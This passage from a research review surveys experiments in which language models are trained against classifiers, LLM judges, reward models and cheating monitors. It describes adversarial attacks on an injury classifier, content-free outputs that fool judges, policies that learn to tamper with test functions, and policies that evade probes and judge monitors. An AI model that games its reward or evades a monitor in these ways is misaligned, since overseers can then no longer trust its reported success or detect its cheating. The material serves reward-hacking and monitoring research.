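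The fresh search found errors in the hardened judge that the policy didn't find during training. A developer who looked at only one of these results would reach a different conclusion about whether the hardening had worked, depending on which one it was. The experiment covered only one policy and one judge, so a more capable policy or a longer run might well have found some of the remaining errors.

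### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, made a thorough early attempt to build a text gate that could withstand attack. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a system that read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A classifier had to block any fourth sentence that introduced an injury to a character. The team chose injuries because ordinary people can recognize them fairly easily. The classifier was small, with 304 million parameters, and learned from 166,210 human-labeled examples. When a labeler was unsure, the team counted the example as injurious.

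The classifier gave each sentence a score from 0 to 1, with a higher score meaning an injury was more likely. The team looked for the strictest threshold that didn't noticeably hurt the writing, and the gate ended up rejecting any sentence that scored above 0.00174.

The team then tested the gate on 100,033 new examples, of which 2,447 contained injuries. The gate missed 2 of those and rejected 25.5% of the harmless sentences. These false rejects did little harm, because the generator could produce another sentence. Raters preferred a filtered sentence to an unfiltered one 49.3% of the time, and 50% would have meant no loss of quality.

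About 72,700 harmless sentences passed along with the 2 injurious ones, so about 2.8 in 100,000 passes were injurious, compared with 2.4% of sentences before filtering. The team's own estimate, which weights each prompt by one over its pass rate, was 3.0 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 7.0. They used this weighting because a system that resamples until something passes serves every prompt equally, but the test set contains relatively few passes from prompts where most attempts fail. Ziegler and colleagues warn that the real rate could be substantially higher if the sample missed a few heavily weighted failures.

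At that rate, someone reading random sentences the classifier had passed would read about 33,000 to find one injury, which would take more than 90 hours at ten seconds per sentence. Contractors who tried to fool the classifier needed 20 minutes on average, or 13 with an editing tool. The tool highlighted the words that most affected the score and suggested plausible replacements, sorted by how much each one lowered it.

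The team ran three rounds of adversarial training, using attacks that contractors wrote by hand, automatic paraphrases of those attacks, and rewrites made with the tool. They kept the total number of training examples the same so that any improvement would come from the kind of data and not the amount.

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed, out of 2,447 | 2 | 2 |
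| Harmless sentences rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| Estimated injuries per 100,000 filtered outputs | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Average time to find a miss by hand | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a miss with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time an attack took. It had no measurable effect on performance on ordinary text, but each classifier missed only two or three examples, so the test could have detected only a large change. The final classifier resisted most attacks that had worked on earlier versions. Attacks on the final classifier worked almost as well on the earlier versions, so most of its remaining errors had been there from the start.

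Most of the examples the contractors found were borderline, such as a sentence implying that someone had died in the past. But a researcher using the tool got a blatant case past the classifier in about an hour. It began "His heart exploded, and he died instantly" and continued with a rambling clause about camouflaged ships and disguised pilots.

The team later decided that its first public account of the project had been too positive. It had fallen well short of its goal, a system that never produced an injury as far as anyone could tell. In a follow-up check, the team found that the classifier had learned little from the attacks. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it labeled more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-made attacks as harmless, though most of them contained injuries. The team suspected that much of the increase in attack time came from the classifier learning to recognize signs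 of the attack method, which wouldn't help against other attacks.

The team also thought it could have run the project better. It had told contractors to push the score as low as possible, which favored borderline injuries over blatant ones, and it had updated the classifier only once while collecting the attacks made with tools. So it didn't take its results as evidence that adversarial training can't produce a robust gate.

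The estimate of 3 in 100,000 applies to a generator not trained to pass the classifier. Filtering rejected 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed, so it applied only mild selection pressure. The attack times show that many more misses existed, but they don't show whether a policy in training would have found them.

### How a policy's search differs from an attacker's

An attacker usually gets much more information from each attempt. Ziegler and colleagues published a record of one attack on an intermediate version of their classifier. Over 23 minutes, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.27, then to 0.066, and finally, after rising and falling several times, to 0.002. The attacker could see after each edit whether it had helped. A pass/fail gate with the strict threshold would have rejected every version before the last, so an attacker who saw only verdicts would have seen no progress until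 then.

A policy can recover some of this information by averaging over many outputs. Suppose that answers with a certain opening phrase pass 6% of the time and other answers pass 5% of the time. No single verdict reveals the difference, but if half of the answers use the phrase, about 8,300 answers are enough for the difference to reach two standard errors. DeepSeek's run produced that many answers every 16 or 17 steps. Training updates add up in the same way without an explicit statistical test, so a policy can drift toward a feature that raises its pass rate only slightly.

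The policy also has to write the bad output itself. Redwood's contractors could start from an injurious sentence, replace any word and even rewrite the story before it. A policy in training can't change the prompt, and it learns only from outputs it samples. The classifier really does miss the exploding heart followed by camouflaged ships, but a story generator would hardly ever write it. Gupta and Joshi's results for judge models show how much this can matter. Token sequences from the *AdvJudge-Zero* search pushed false-accept rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. When the researchers appended more realistic tokens, the rates were 27.5% to 58% for judges based on Llama models and at most 23% for those based on Qwen and Gemma models.

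A policy trained against a gate has an easier task than an attacker in one respect. An attacker needs an output that is bad and also passes, so someone has to check that it is bad. The policy is rewarded for passing, whether or not anyone knows that the output is bad. Ziegler and colleagues at Redwood ran into this difficulty when they tried to train a language model to write attacks. They had no automatic way to tell whether a sentence contained an injury, so they rewarded the model when two classifiers disagreed about the sentence. The model often found harmless sentences that one classifier wrongly rejected, and its outputs became repetitive. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that policies can't find bad outputs that pass.

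The policy also gets far more attempts and keeps what works. An attack time of 26 minutes is a serious obstacle for a person who has to repeat the work for every new miss, but a policy may need to find a trick only once, because training updates can then spread it to other prompts.

### A reward model that resisted attack but not training

A gate can do well against attackers and still fail in training. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested *process reward models*, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. These models give graded scores, so a policy gets more information from them than from a pass/fail gate.

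For the attack, the researchers took eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. They used gradients to choose up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores when added to the solutions. Separately, they used GRPO to train a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on AIME problems, with the reward model's score as the only reward.

| | Skywork reward model (1.5 billion parameters) | Qwen reward model (7 billion parameters) |
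|---|---|---|
| Score of flawed solutions | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Score with 100 attack tokens added | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Score reached by the trained policy | above 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Accuracy of the trained policy | 3–4% at its peak | fell to 0% |

The attack worked very well on the Skywork model and not at all on the Qwen model. But in training, the policy reached a perfect score from the Qwen model within 100 steps by answering every problem with the same sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Someone choosing between the two models based on the attack results would have picked the Qwen model.

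The two results are compatible because the policy could change more than the attack could. The Qwen model checks for the first wrong step, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. The attack could only add tokens in front of a flawed solution, so the flawed steps remained and still lowered the score. The policy could omit the solution and write a sentence with no mathematics, which contains no wrong step.

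The failed attack was weak evidence of robustness. Adding the best 100-token sequence gave a lower score than adding nothing, so either the search was poor or any insertion at that position hurts the score. Neither explanation rules out high-scoring bad outputs. Tiwari and colleagues came closer to the real weakness with a much simpler test. When they deleted the question and kept the solution, the Qwen model's score fell by only 0.07 on average, so the score hardly depended on whether the text answered the question.

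The policy trained against the Skywork model exploited it differently, by writing elaborate but wrong solutions. To measure how much of the gain in score came from style, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.25 before training to 0.64, and rewording lowered it to 0.47, so 43% of the gain depended on wording. The other 57% probably reflected little improvement in the mathematics, because accuracy on the training problems stayed near zero.

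The experiment's policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could honestly solve very few AIME problems, so training had almost no correct solutions to reinforce. With easier problems, training would also have reinforced honest solutions, although these could at best have tied with the empty sentence's perfect score.

Converting the Qwen model's score to pass/fail wouldn't have blocked the exploit, because a score of 1.0 passes at any threshold. The exploit was also probably easy to learn, since language models often begin a solution with a sentence like this one and the policy only had to learn to stop after it. Requiring a final answer would have blocked this output, but an attack that only added tokens to full solutions couldn't have shown that the rule was needed.

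## What happened when models were trained against judges of correctness?

The reward model that gave a perfect score to a single empty sentence had no answer key, but a judge that has one can fail in nearly the same way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered this when one of their own training runs collapsed, as they report in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*.

### A judge with the answer key

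The policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model about ten times its size. The judge received the question, the policy's response and the correct answer, and output yes or no. Training used 30,000 questions with four responses to each. Responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens during training, and the KL divergence rose sharply. The KL penalty's coefficient was only 0.01, so a divergence of ten nats lowered the reward by about 0.1, while a pass added 1.

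Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. About 94% of its outputs were the same two-word heading, and nearly all the rest were an introductory sentence with no answer after it. The judge approved about 90% of these outputs. The researchers describe only one collapsed run, which shows that this can happen but not how often.

The judge did well on the usual measures. It scored 94.3% on VerifyBench, a public test of such judges, and its agreement with human graders was 0.88, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced the answers to five sets of questions with ten different content-free responses, the judge accepted 67% of them on average, and 88% on a set of grade-school math problems. If the judge caught most of its honest mistakes, a policy that can solve half of its questions would pass little more than half the time by trying to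 solve them, so it would pass more often by giving content-free responses.

Other judges had the same weakness to different degrees. Llama-3-70B accepted 81% of the content-free responses, GPT-4o 15%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12% and o1 6%. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current judges may well do better.

Larger judges weren't safer. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the false-accept rate averaged 13% for the 7B judge and 67% for the 72B judge. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the question themselves and compare their own answer, instead of the policy's, with the key. Hiding the question from the 72B judge cut false accepts on the grade-school problems from 88% to zero, which fits this explanation, but on open-ended questions it cut them only from 62% to 50%. Having the judge reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72B judge's average to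 51% but raised the 7B judge's to 40%.

Zhao and colleagues propose fixing this by retraining the judge. They had another model write solutions to 20,000 questions, kept only the first sentence of each solution and labeled it as an incorrect answer. They added these examples to the 160,000 labeled ones released with *Crossing the Reward Bridge* and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the mixture. The new judge accepted 0.1% of the content-free responses and agreed with human graders about as well as before.

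Most of that improvement came from the older data, since a judge trained on the 160,000 examples alone accepted only 1.1%. The added examples mattered more for the worst case, which a policy would benefit from finding and which fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. But Zhao and colleagues didn't train a policy against the new judge. They tested it on responses much like the ones it was trained to reject, and *AdvJudge-Zero*'s new searches against hardened judges show that other weaknesses can remain.

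### Rules, judges and mixtures of the two

Huang, Zeng and colleagues compared rule-based and model-based checkers of mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), which Gupta and Joshi summarize. At most 1% of the answers that the rule-based checkers passed were wrong, but these checkers rejected 7% to 14% of correct mathematical answers on average, and 42% to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. A policy trained against them showed no sign of hacking, but it ended up less accurate than it could have been.

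A *generative* judge, which writes its verdict as text, recognized more correct answers when fine-tuned for the job, but the policy learned to exploit it. Near step 450, the training reward diverged from the trusted measure. This didn't happen with a *discriminative* judge, which outputs a score directly. That judge had also resisted simple attack patterns that fooled generative judges in up to 78% of cases. Gupta and Joshi don't report how many seeds they used for these runs.

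Huang and colleagues also tried applying the rule first and a model second, which raised accuracy by 2.3 points and training time by about 26%. But if the model can overturn the rule's rejections, the combination also accepts the wrong answers that the model accepts.

Rule-based checkers can also have exploitable errors if they check something easier than what the designer wants. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by Helff and colleagues on logic puzzles in which the task was to find a general rule. The checker checked only the labels that the rule predicted, so policies learned to list the labels without finding a rule. The reward used in training and the true reward began to diverge around step 250. A stricter checker, which also tested the answer on relabeled versions of the same puzzle, kept them from diverging.

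*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a set of tasks for AI agents in a simulated smartphone. Its checker compares every action that changes something, such as sending a message, with the actions a human annotator specified. It uses exact matching for fields like identifiers and a judge model for free text, with added checks against hacking. It also tests whether actions happened in the right order and on time.

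On 450 hand-labeled attempts, 99% of what the mixed checker passed was correct, compared with 53% for a judge model working alone. With the other rates Froger and colleagues report, these figures imply that the mixed checker passed about 0.5% of failed attempts and the lone judge about a third. These rates come from a fixed sample, not from a policy adapting to the checker. Such a policy would have the most room to exploit the mixed checker in free text, because exact matching leaves very little.

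A judge's accuracy on a fixed sample predicts, to some extent, how well training against it will work. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the VerifyBench researchers' experiments, training against judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while training against judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. In Plesner and colleagues' coding experiments, the best reward was 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter one. But Zhao's run collapsed even though its judge scored above 92% on VerifyBench.

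### Seeds that never found the weakness

Repeated runs against the same judge can end very differently. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, *AdvJudge-Zero* used ten random seeds in its training experiments on a set of competition mathematics problems. Five of the ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs, which the policy settled on within about 170 steps. The median run had 168 false accepts, about a quarter of the average, so a few runs account for most of the total.

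Five of the ten runs collapsed, so the chance that a new run collapses could be anywhere from about 19% to 81% (a 95% interval). If it is 50%, a developer who trains three seeds will see no collapses one time in eight. A single run without a collapse is therefore weak evidence that a gate works.

### A model that grades itself

Some developers let a model judge its own answers when no answer key exists. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) tested this on grade-school math, which does have an answer key, so that the key could be hidden from the judge and used as a trusted check. Qwen3-4B served as both policy and judge. The policy wrote four answers to each question. Where the judge accepted one and rejected another, direct preference optimization (DPO) made the accepted answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

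Zhou made the policy answer in a fixed format without reasoning first, which held its accuracy near 20%. The pass rate and accuracy below are averages over three seeds on 1,319 new questions. The false-accept rate comes from one seed, and the last row is calculated from the other rows.

| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 72% | 94% |
| True accuracy | 21% | 20% |
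| False-accept rate | 65% | 91% |
| Bad share among passes | about 72% | about 79% |

The model's accuracy barely changed, though someone who saw only the judge's verdicts would think the model had become excellent. Most of what the judge passed was already wrong at the start of training, so this isn't a case of a rare miss becoming common.

In a control run, Zhou used the answer key as the reward. True accuracy rose by 3 points, and the judge's pass rate did not outpace it. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. But doing so gave up only about those 3 points of accuracy, because two rounds of training on 128 questions each couldn't teach the model much even with the answer key.

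The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of questions the policy gets wrong, so a more accurate policy limits the gap to a smaller maximum. When Zhou let the policy reason before answering, it began at 84% accuracy and the gap after training was 9 points instead of 74. That result comes from a single seed. On a set of factual questions, where the policy began at 89% accuracy, the pass rate stayed slightly below accuracy. In the restricted format, the gap remained large even for larger policies, at between 53 and 64 points across Qwen3 models from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

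Zhou also ran the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds while accuracy stayed flat. In the other two, neither the pass rate nor the false-accept rate rose. All five runs used the same gate and procedure, so the different outcomes seem to be due to chance in what the policy sampled.

### Why more judges didn't help

Judges that Zhou's policy had never trained against also accepted more of its wrong answers after training. The false-accept rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. When Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges all had to approve an answer, 65% of wrong answers still passed after training, averaged over three seeds.

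Training with the three-judge panel as the reward raised the share of the policy's wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge, which was not used in training, rose from 56% to 85%.

Zhou explains this with a simple model. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks, and let $q_i(s)$ be judge $i$'s chance of accepting a wrong answer with plausibility $s$. If the judges' remaining errors are independent, a panel that must agree unanimously has a false-accept rate of

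$$\mathbb{E}_s\left[\prod_i q_i(s)\right] \;\ge\; \prod_i \mathbb{E}_s\left[q_i(s)\right]$$

The right-hand side is the rate for judges that err independently. The panel does worse because all its members accept the same plausible wrong answers, and training moves the policy toward those answers. In Zhou's data, the three judges unanimously accepted 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 expected if their errors were independent. This excess from shared errors is modest, and much of the panel's failure comes from each judge accepting too many wrong answers on its own.

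### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then changed what the judge had to do before giving a verdict. When told to recompute the answer and reject if uncertain, the judge still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Requiring it to write down its own answer before comparing, with the policy's answer still visible, cut this to 1.2%. Both figures come from a set of 128 questions, so 1.2% means the judge accepted about one of roughly a hundred wrong answers.

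If a judge reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match, it can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Therefore

$$\text{false-accept rate} \;\le\; 1 - \text{judge's own accuracy}$$

where the accuracy is on the questions the policy got wrong. Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems, which puts the ceiling near 7%. A rate of 71.9% is possible only if the answer it was shown had influenced it.

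The drop to 1.2% came from testing answers that a policy had already learned to write against the ordinary judge. For training, Zhou used a stricter version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer. Over three seeds, it passed none of about 380 wrong answers, which puts the false-accept rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. The gate was in effect an ordinary answer checker using a key that the judge wrote, which was right 93% of the time. Accuracy also stayed about flat under this reward.

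Zhou tried the same version on three Gemma seeds, and none showed inflation. One had shown no inflation under the ordinary judge either, so only the other two Gemma seeds are evidence that this version prevents it.

The method needs a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge and policy were the same model, but the judge was far more accurate because the policy had to answer without reasoning. In ordinary use, a model that gets a problem wrong may well make the same mistake when it judges. In a test on programming problems that used best-of-16 selection instead of training, answering first reduced the gap between an 8-billion-parameter judge's approval rate and true success from 38 to 23 points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

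### Judges that reason, and a trusted check that failed

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no final answer for a judge to compare. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before grading is harder to exploit. The judges gave scores from 0 to 9 instead of a pass or fail. As in Gao and colleagues' experiments on reward models, a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, stood in for the true reward. It labeled the smaller judges' training data and later scored the finished policies on 1,000 held-out requests.

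After fine-tuning, reasoning judges agreed with the large model only slightly better than non-reasoning judges did, but the difference was much larger when policies were trained against them. Policies trained against non-reasoning judges, which had up to 14 billion parameters, got higher and higher scores from their judge, while the scores the large model gave them eventually fell. Policies trained against reasoning judges got very high scores from both their judge and the large model.

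Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the second group had learned to write refusals that the large model rated as excellent. The researchers had already added an instruction and formatting safeguards to the large model's prompt to prevent this kind of exploit. Other judges also rated the refusals highly. In a public creative-writing comparison graded by GPT-4.1, a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B beat the baseline model about 90% of the time and ranked above several frontier models of 2025.

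The large model used as the trusted check had the same weakness as the reasoning judges used in training. This may be partly because the judges learned from the large model's written reasoning, and so may have copied its weaknesses along with its standards. Judges trained without that reasoning produced policies that the large model rated lower. If the researchers had not read the outputs, they would have concluded that reasoning judges solve reward hacking.

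This also affects how to read other studies that use a stronger judge to measure true reward. An exact answer key or a person reading samples gives firmer evidence.

### Leaky tests that did no measurable harm

Zhang's experiment on weak test suites is the most careful of these studies, and it found almost no damage. He trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 programming tasks with two different pass/fail checks, the original tests and the much larger suite. Everything else was identical, including the five random seeds. He also decided in advance that a loss of 1.5 percentage points on new tasks would count as harm.

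After 400 steps, the policy trained on the weak tests was 0.20 points behind. The 95% upper limit on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin. Two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, also stayed within the margin.

No harm appeared partly because the training had little effect. The policies improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new tasks from the same collection and by 1.6 to 1.7 on a second set. The data can't rule out a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the total improvement. Training that improved the policies more might also reveal more damage.

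The weak tests did reward many wrong programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and marked the tasks where some passed the original tests but failed the larger suite. During training, 46% of the programs that passed the original tests on those tasks failed the larger suite, compared with 2% on the other tasks. In 12% to 14% of the groups that contained any passing program, every passing program failed the larger suite, so the update favored only wrong programs.

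Yet false accepts rose only from 14.5% of passes in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last, which is within the noise. Zhang found nothing in them that looked like a deliberate trick. On the task that contributed the most false accepts, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. The untrained models already made most of the same characteristic mistakes, which passed the weak tests. This fits the earlier result that a gate which doesn't distinguish among accepted outputs tends to preserve their mix.

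There is weak evidence of local harm. On new tasks whose own tests were leaky, the policy trained on weak tests finished 1.6 points behind. Five tasks account for 60% of that gap, Zhang looked for it only after seeing the data, and it didn't clearly appear in the other two models.

The larger test suite removed the inflated reward but improved ability only slightly. Repairing only the worst tasks would take less work. Gupta and Joshi report that fixing 18 test suites would eliminate about half of the false accepts.

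### What separated the runs

The table uses error rates on fixed outputs, some of which researchers measured only after a run had failed.

| Gate | Error on fixed outputs | Outcome of training | Repair tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72B judge with answer key, Zhao and colleagues | accepts 67% of content-free responses | collapse, one run | retrained judge accepts 0.1%, no policy trained against it |
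| Yes/no judge, *AdvJudge-Zero* | searched-for tokens often fool it | 5 of 10 seeds collapsed on mathematics | fine-tuning on the tokens prevented the collapses |
| Rule checker, Huang and colleagues | rejects 7–14% of correct math answers | lower final accuracy | adding a model check gained 2.3 points |
| Fine-tuned generative judge, Huang and colleagues | simple patterns fool such judges up to 78% of the time | true reward fell away near step 450 | a discriminative judge was not hacked |
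| Qwen judging itself, Zhou | accepts 65% of wrong answers | pass rate up 22 points, accuracy flat, 3 seeds | solving without seeing the answer, no false accepts in 3 seeds |
| Gemma judging itself, Zhou | accepts 54% of wrong answers | pass rate inflated in 3 of 5 seeds | the same, no inflation in 3 seeds |
| Non-reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues | close to reasoning judges after fine-tuning | gold score fell | scoring guides from the large model didn't help |
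| Reasoning judges, Liu and colleagues | slightly better agreement | gold score rose through refusals that fooled it | safeguards in the large model's prompt didn't prevent it |
| Weak unit tests, Zhang | 15% of passes fail the larger suite | reward up 8.4 points, accuracy nearly unchanged, 5 seeds | larger suite removed the inflation |

As in Li and colleagues' small multiplication network, the most important factor seems to be whether one kind of output works on many prompts. The heading in Zhao's run passed on nearly any question, while a wrong program that passes one task's weak tests is useless on the next task.

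The policy also has to come across the weakness, which Zhao's policy could do just by stopping after its opening words. Even so, half of the *AdvJudge-Zero* seeds and two of Zhou's five Gemma seeds didn't collapse or inflate.

Honest success may also protect a run. Zhou's gap was small where the policy was already accurate, because honest answers earned most of the available reward. Zhang's policies could also pass many tasks honestly. On the leakiest tasks, though, nearly all of their passes failed the larger suite, and the false accepts still didn't grow. So a shortage of honest passes doesn't seem enough to cause a collapse when the errors have no trick in common.

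No experiment has varied these conditions one at a time with a gate whose errors weren't planted. Zhao's and Zhang's runs differ in policy, task, training algorithm and kind of error. Egashira and colleagues held everything else fixed, but they planted the errors. The policies in all these runs had at most 14 billion parameters, and it isn't clear whether a larger one would exploit a judge's errors more or less. It could earn more reward by answering correctly, which would make a shortcut less valuable, but it could also write wrong answers that are harder for a judge to catch.

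## What happens when the gate is a monitor for cheating?

A monitor for cheating has to take away reward that another check gives. This conflict between checks made rare misses grow in the formula for the gated optimum. Wong and colleagues studied the conflict in 670 training runs with Qwen3-4B, a small language model.

The experiments used three tasks, each with a loophole. In the coding task, a program earned 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling, but the policy could define its own version of the function that ran the tests. In medical chat, a wrong answer earned half credit if it agreed with the patient's suggestion. In the biography task, the reward gave double weight to the number of factual claims, so inventing facts raised the reward. The policy wrote 256 answers per step without reasoning first, and each setup ran with ten seeds.

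In *Steering RL Training* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2025), an earlier study of the same coding task, the untrained model cheated by tampering with the tests in 0.09% of its answers, or about once every four training steps. Within 80 to 100 steps, or roughly 20,000 to 25,000 answers, cheats outnumbered correct answers in every unmonitored run. The starting rate was close to the 1 in 1,000 of the running example, so a miss that rare can grow to outnumber correct answers.

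### Monitors set to flag 5% of honest answers

Wong and colleagues tried two kinds of monitor. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It was trained on examples of deception in other tasks, but not on this cheat. The other was a judge model, Qwen3 235B, which read the answer. They set both to flag 5% of honest outputs on validation data. A flagged answer lost 3 points, the same amount it could earn by passing the tests.

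Most runs in the coding task still led to cheating, whichever monitor was used. Policies trained against the judge were only slightly better at honest coding than the untrained model, and those trained against the probe were slightly worse.

With these thresholds, the judge missed 33% of cheats on held-out coding answers and the probe missed 49%. A short calculation shows whether that was good enough. Suppose the monitor misses a fraction $m$ of cheats and flags a fraction $f$ of honest answers, and the policy honestly solves a fraction $s$ of the problems. If all the code compiles and every cheat works, the average rewards are

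$$\text{cheating: } 0.5 + 3m \qquad\qquad \text{honest work: } 0.5 + 3s - 3f$$

Honest work therefore earns more reward only if $s > m + f$. Cheating usually began when the policy was solving about 35% of problems.

| Monitor | Cheats missed | Honest answers flagged | Solve rate at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 49% | 9.6% | 59% |
| Qwen3 235B judge | 33% | 3.5% | 36% |
| GLM 5.1 judge | 33% | 4.2% | 37% |
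| DeepSeek V4 Flash judge | 16% | 11% | 27% |
| Kimi K2.5 judge | 13% | 4.7% | 18% |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 30% | 30% | 60% |
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 10% | 10% | 20% |

With the probe, cheating earned much more reward than honest work even before the policy had adapted to the probe. With the Qwen judge, the two earned about the same. So the failures aren't all due to evasion. Both monitors missed too many cheats for a penalty of that size to make honest work clearly more rewarding.

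The averages also don't show what happens on hard problems. When the policy can't solve a problem, $s$ is zero and cheating earns more reward than an honest attempt, however few cheats the monitor misses. *Steering RL Training* describes a run where this happened with a simulated monitor that was right 90% of the time. Cheats earned 0.8 points on average and failed honest attempts earned 0.5, so cheating spread. A penalty of 4 points would have lowered the average for cheats to −0.1, but it would also have taken more points from honest answers that were wrongly flagged.

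Easier problems reduced cheating even without a monitor. The untrained model solved 20% of the standard problems. When Wong and colleagues switched to a set of which it solved 49%, the share of unmonitored runs that turned to cheating fell from 100% to 60%. Cheating also started about 70 steps later on average, and another 400 steps of training changed little. Cheating still earned full reward every time, so the easier problems probably helped because a cheat gets a smaller advantage when more of the other answers in its group also pass. This is the most direct support so far for the idea that solving problems honestly protects a run from turning to cheating, although it comes from one model and one loophole.

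### Why simulated monitors did as well or better

The simulated monitors in the table used the true labels and flipped a fixed share of them at random. Wong and colleagues found that the 70% and 90% versions matched or beat the real probe and judge at both suppressing cheating and preserving honest performance.

The 70% version of the simulated monitor is the more useful comparison, because the 90% version was more accurate than either real monitor on the held-out answers. The Qwen judge was 86% accurate on those answers, and by the calculation above, it made cheating much less rewarding than the 70% monitor did. Yet it did no better in training, probably because its errors were systematic, unlike the simulated monitor's.

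The judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training in the three seeds that the researchers examined for this, which supports the explanation. They also ran an automated comparison of caught and missed cheats, which tested 70 features of the text. Of these, 37 correlated with the judge's accuracy, when chance alone would produce three or four. Each correlation was weak, so no single feature explains much. But several of the features associated with misses became far more common under monitoring. One rose from 5% of cheats in unmonitored runs to 29% in runs with the judge.

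The same answers also got past judges that weren't used in training. On those three seeds, the accuracy of the DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM judges fell by 30% to 34%. As with Zhou's panel, a policy that learns to get past one judge seems to get past others too.

### Probes trained on the cheat, and stronger judges

A monitor can miss fewer cheats if it has been trained on examples of the same kind. Wong and colleagues let three unmonitored runs learn to cheat, trained a probe on their outputs, and then repeated the runs with the probe as a penalty. None of the repeated runs learned to cheat. The probe also suppressed cheating on seven new seeds, which changed the order of the training problems.

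On the new seeds, though, the probe lost much of its ability to detect cheating. The researchers measured this as *representation drift*, the change in the probe's score (from 0 to 1) on the same text when it reads the trained model's activations instead of the original model's. Drift was zero on the three repeated seeds and −0.32 on the new ones. Runs against the original probe, most of which ended in cheating, had drifted by −0.24. So a monitor can suppress cheating while becoming much worse at detecting it.

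Stronger judges did better in training, which tests beforehand wouldn't have predicted. GLM 5.1 and the Qwen judge had nearly identical error rates on the held-out answers, but policies trained against GLM solved 19.4% of test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen and roughly 12% for the untrained model. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy as training went on, though Wong and colleagues say this pattern needs testing on more than four judges. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen but hurt GLM.

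### Penalizing flagged answers or dropping them

A developer can also drop flagged answers from the update, so that they neither gain nor lose probability directly. This is gentler on honest answers than a penalty is, but it can worsen the problem of cheats that the monitor misses.

For example, a group of 16 answers might contain 4 correct programs, 8 wrong ones and 4 cheats, of which the monitor catches 3. With a penalty of 3 points for caught cheats, the correct programs and the missed cheat earn 3.5 each, while the wrong programs and the caught cheats earn 0.5 each. The missed cheat gets an advantage of +1.48 and the three caught cheats get −0.67 each, so the advantages for cheating sum to −0.54. If the developer instead drops the caught cheats, 13 answers remain, and the missed cheat gets +1.26 with no negative advantages from other cheats to offset it.

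More generally, a penalty equal to the reward for passing discourages cheating on balance if the monitor's miss rate is lower than the share of the group that earns full reward. Li and colleagues' condition for the growth of a shared wrong answer has the same form. Dropping a cheat that the monitor catches never directly discourages it.

The results in *Steering RL Training* fit this calculation. Each combination of monitor and method ran on three seeds for 200 steps. Most runs either stayed clean or had cheating rise to 40% to 60% of answers. Cheating exceeded 20% in four runs that dropped flagged answers and in one that penalized them, but with so few runs, the difference could easily be due to chance. At equal monitor accuracy, dropping flagged answers reduced honest performance by 2.3 percentage points less than penalizing them did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 4.3.

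Dropping flagged answers can also fail when the monitor flags most of a batch, because the remaining answers determine the whole update. In two of the runs where cheating broke out, the monitor was by then dropping more than half of all answers, so a few missed cheats had a very large effect.

Even a perfect monitor didn't fully prevent cheating when the developer only dropped the outputs it flagged. In *Steering RL Training*, cheating rose slowly to 0.9% although every cheat had been removed from the updates. Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for 400 steps and saw cheating break out in four of them, a risk that can go unnoticed with only three seeds.

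This happened because the true labels counted an answer as cheating only if the policy had tampered with the tests and its program was wrong. Answers that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem stayed in training and earned full reward, which made tampering in general more common. Penalizing flagged cheats didn't have this problem in the earlier study, presumably because the penalty discouraged tampering whether or not the program was correct.

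### The trade-off between suppression and evasion

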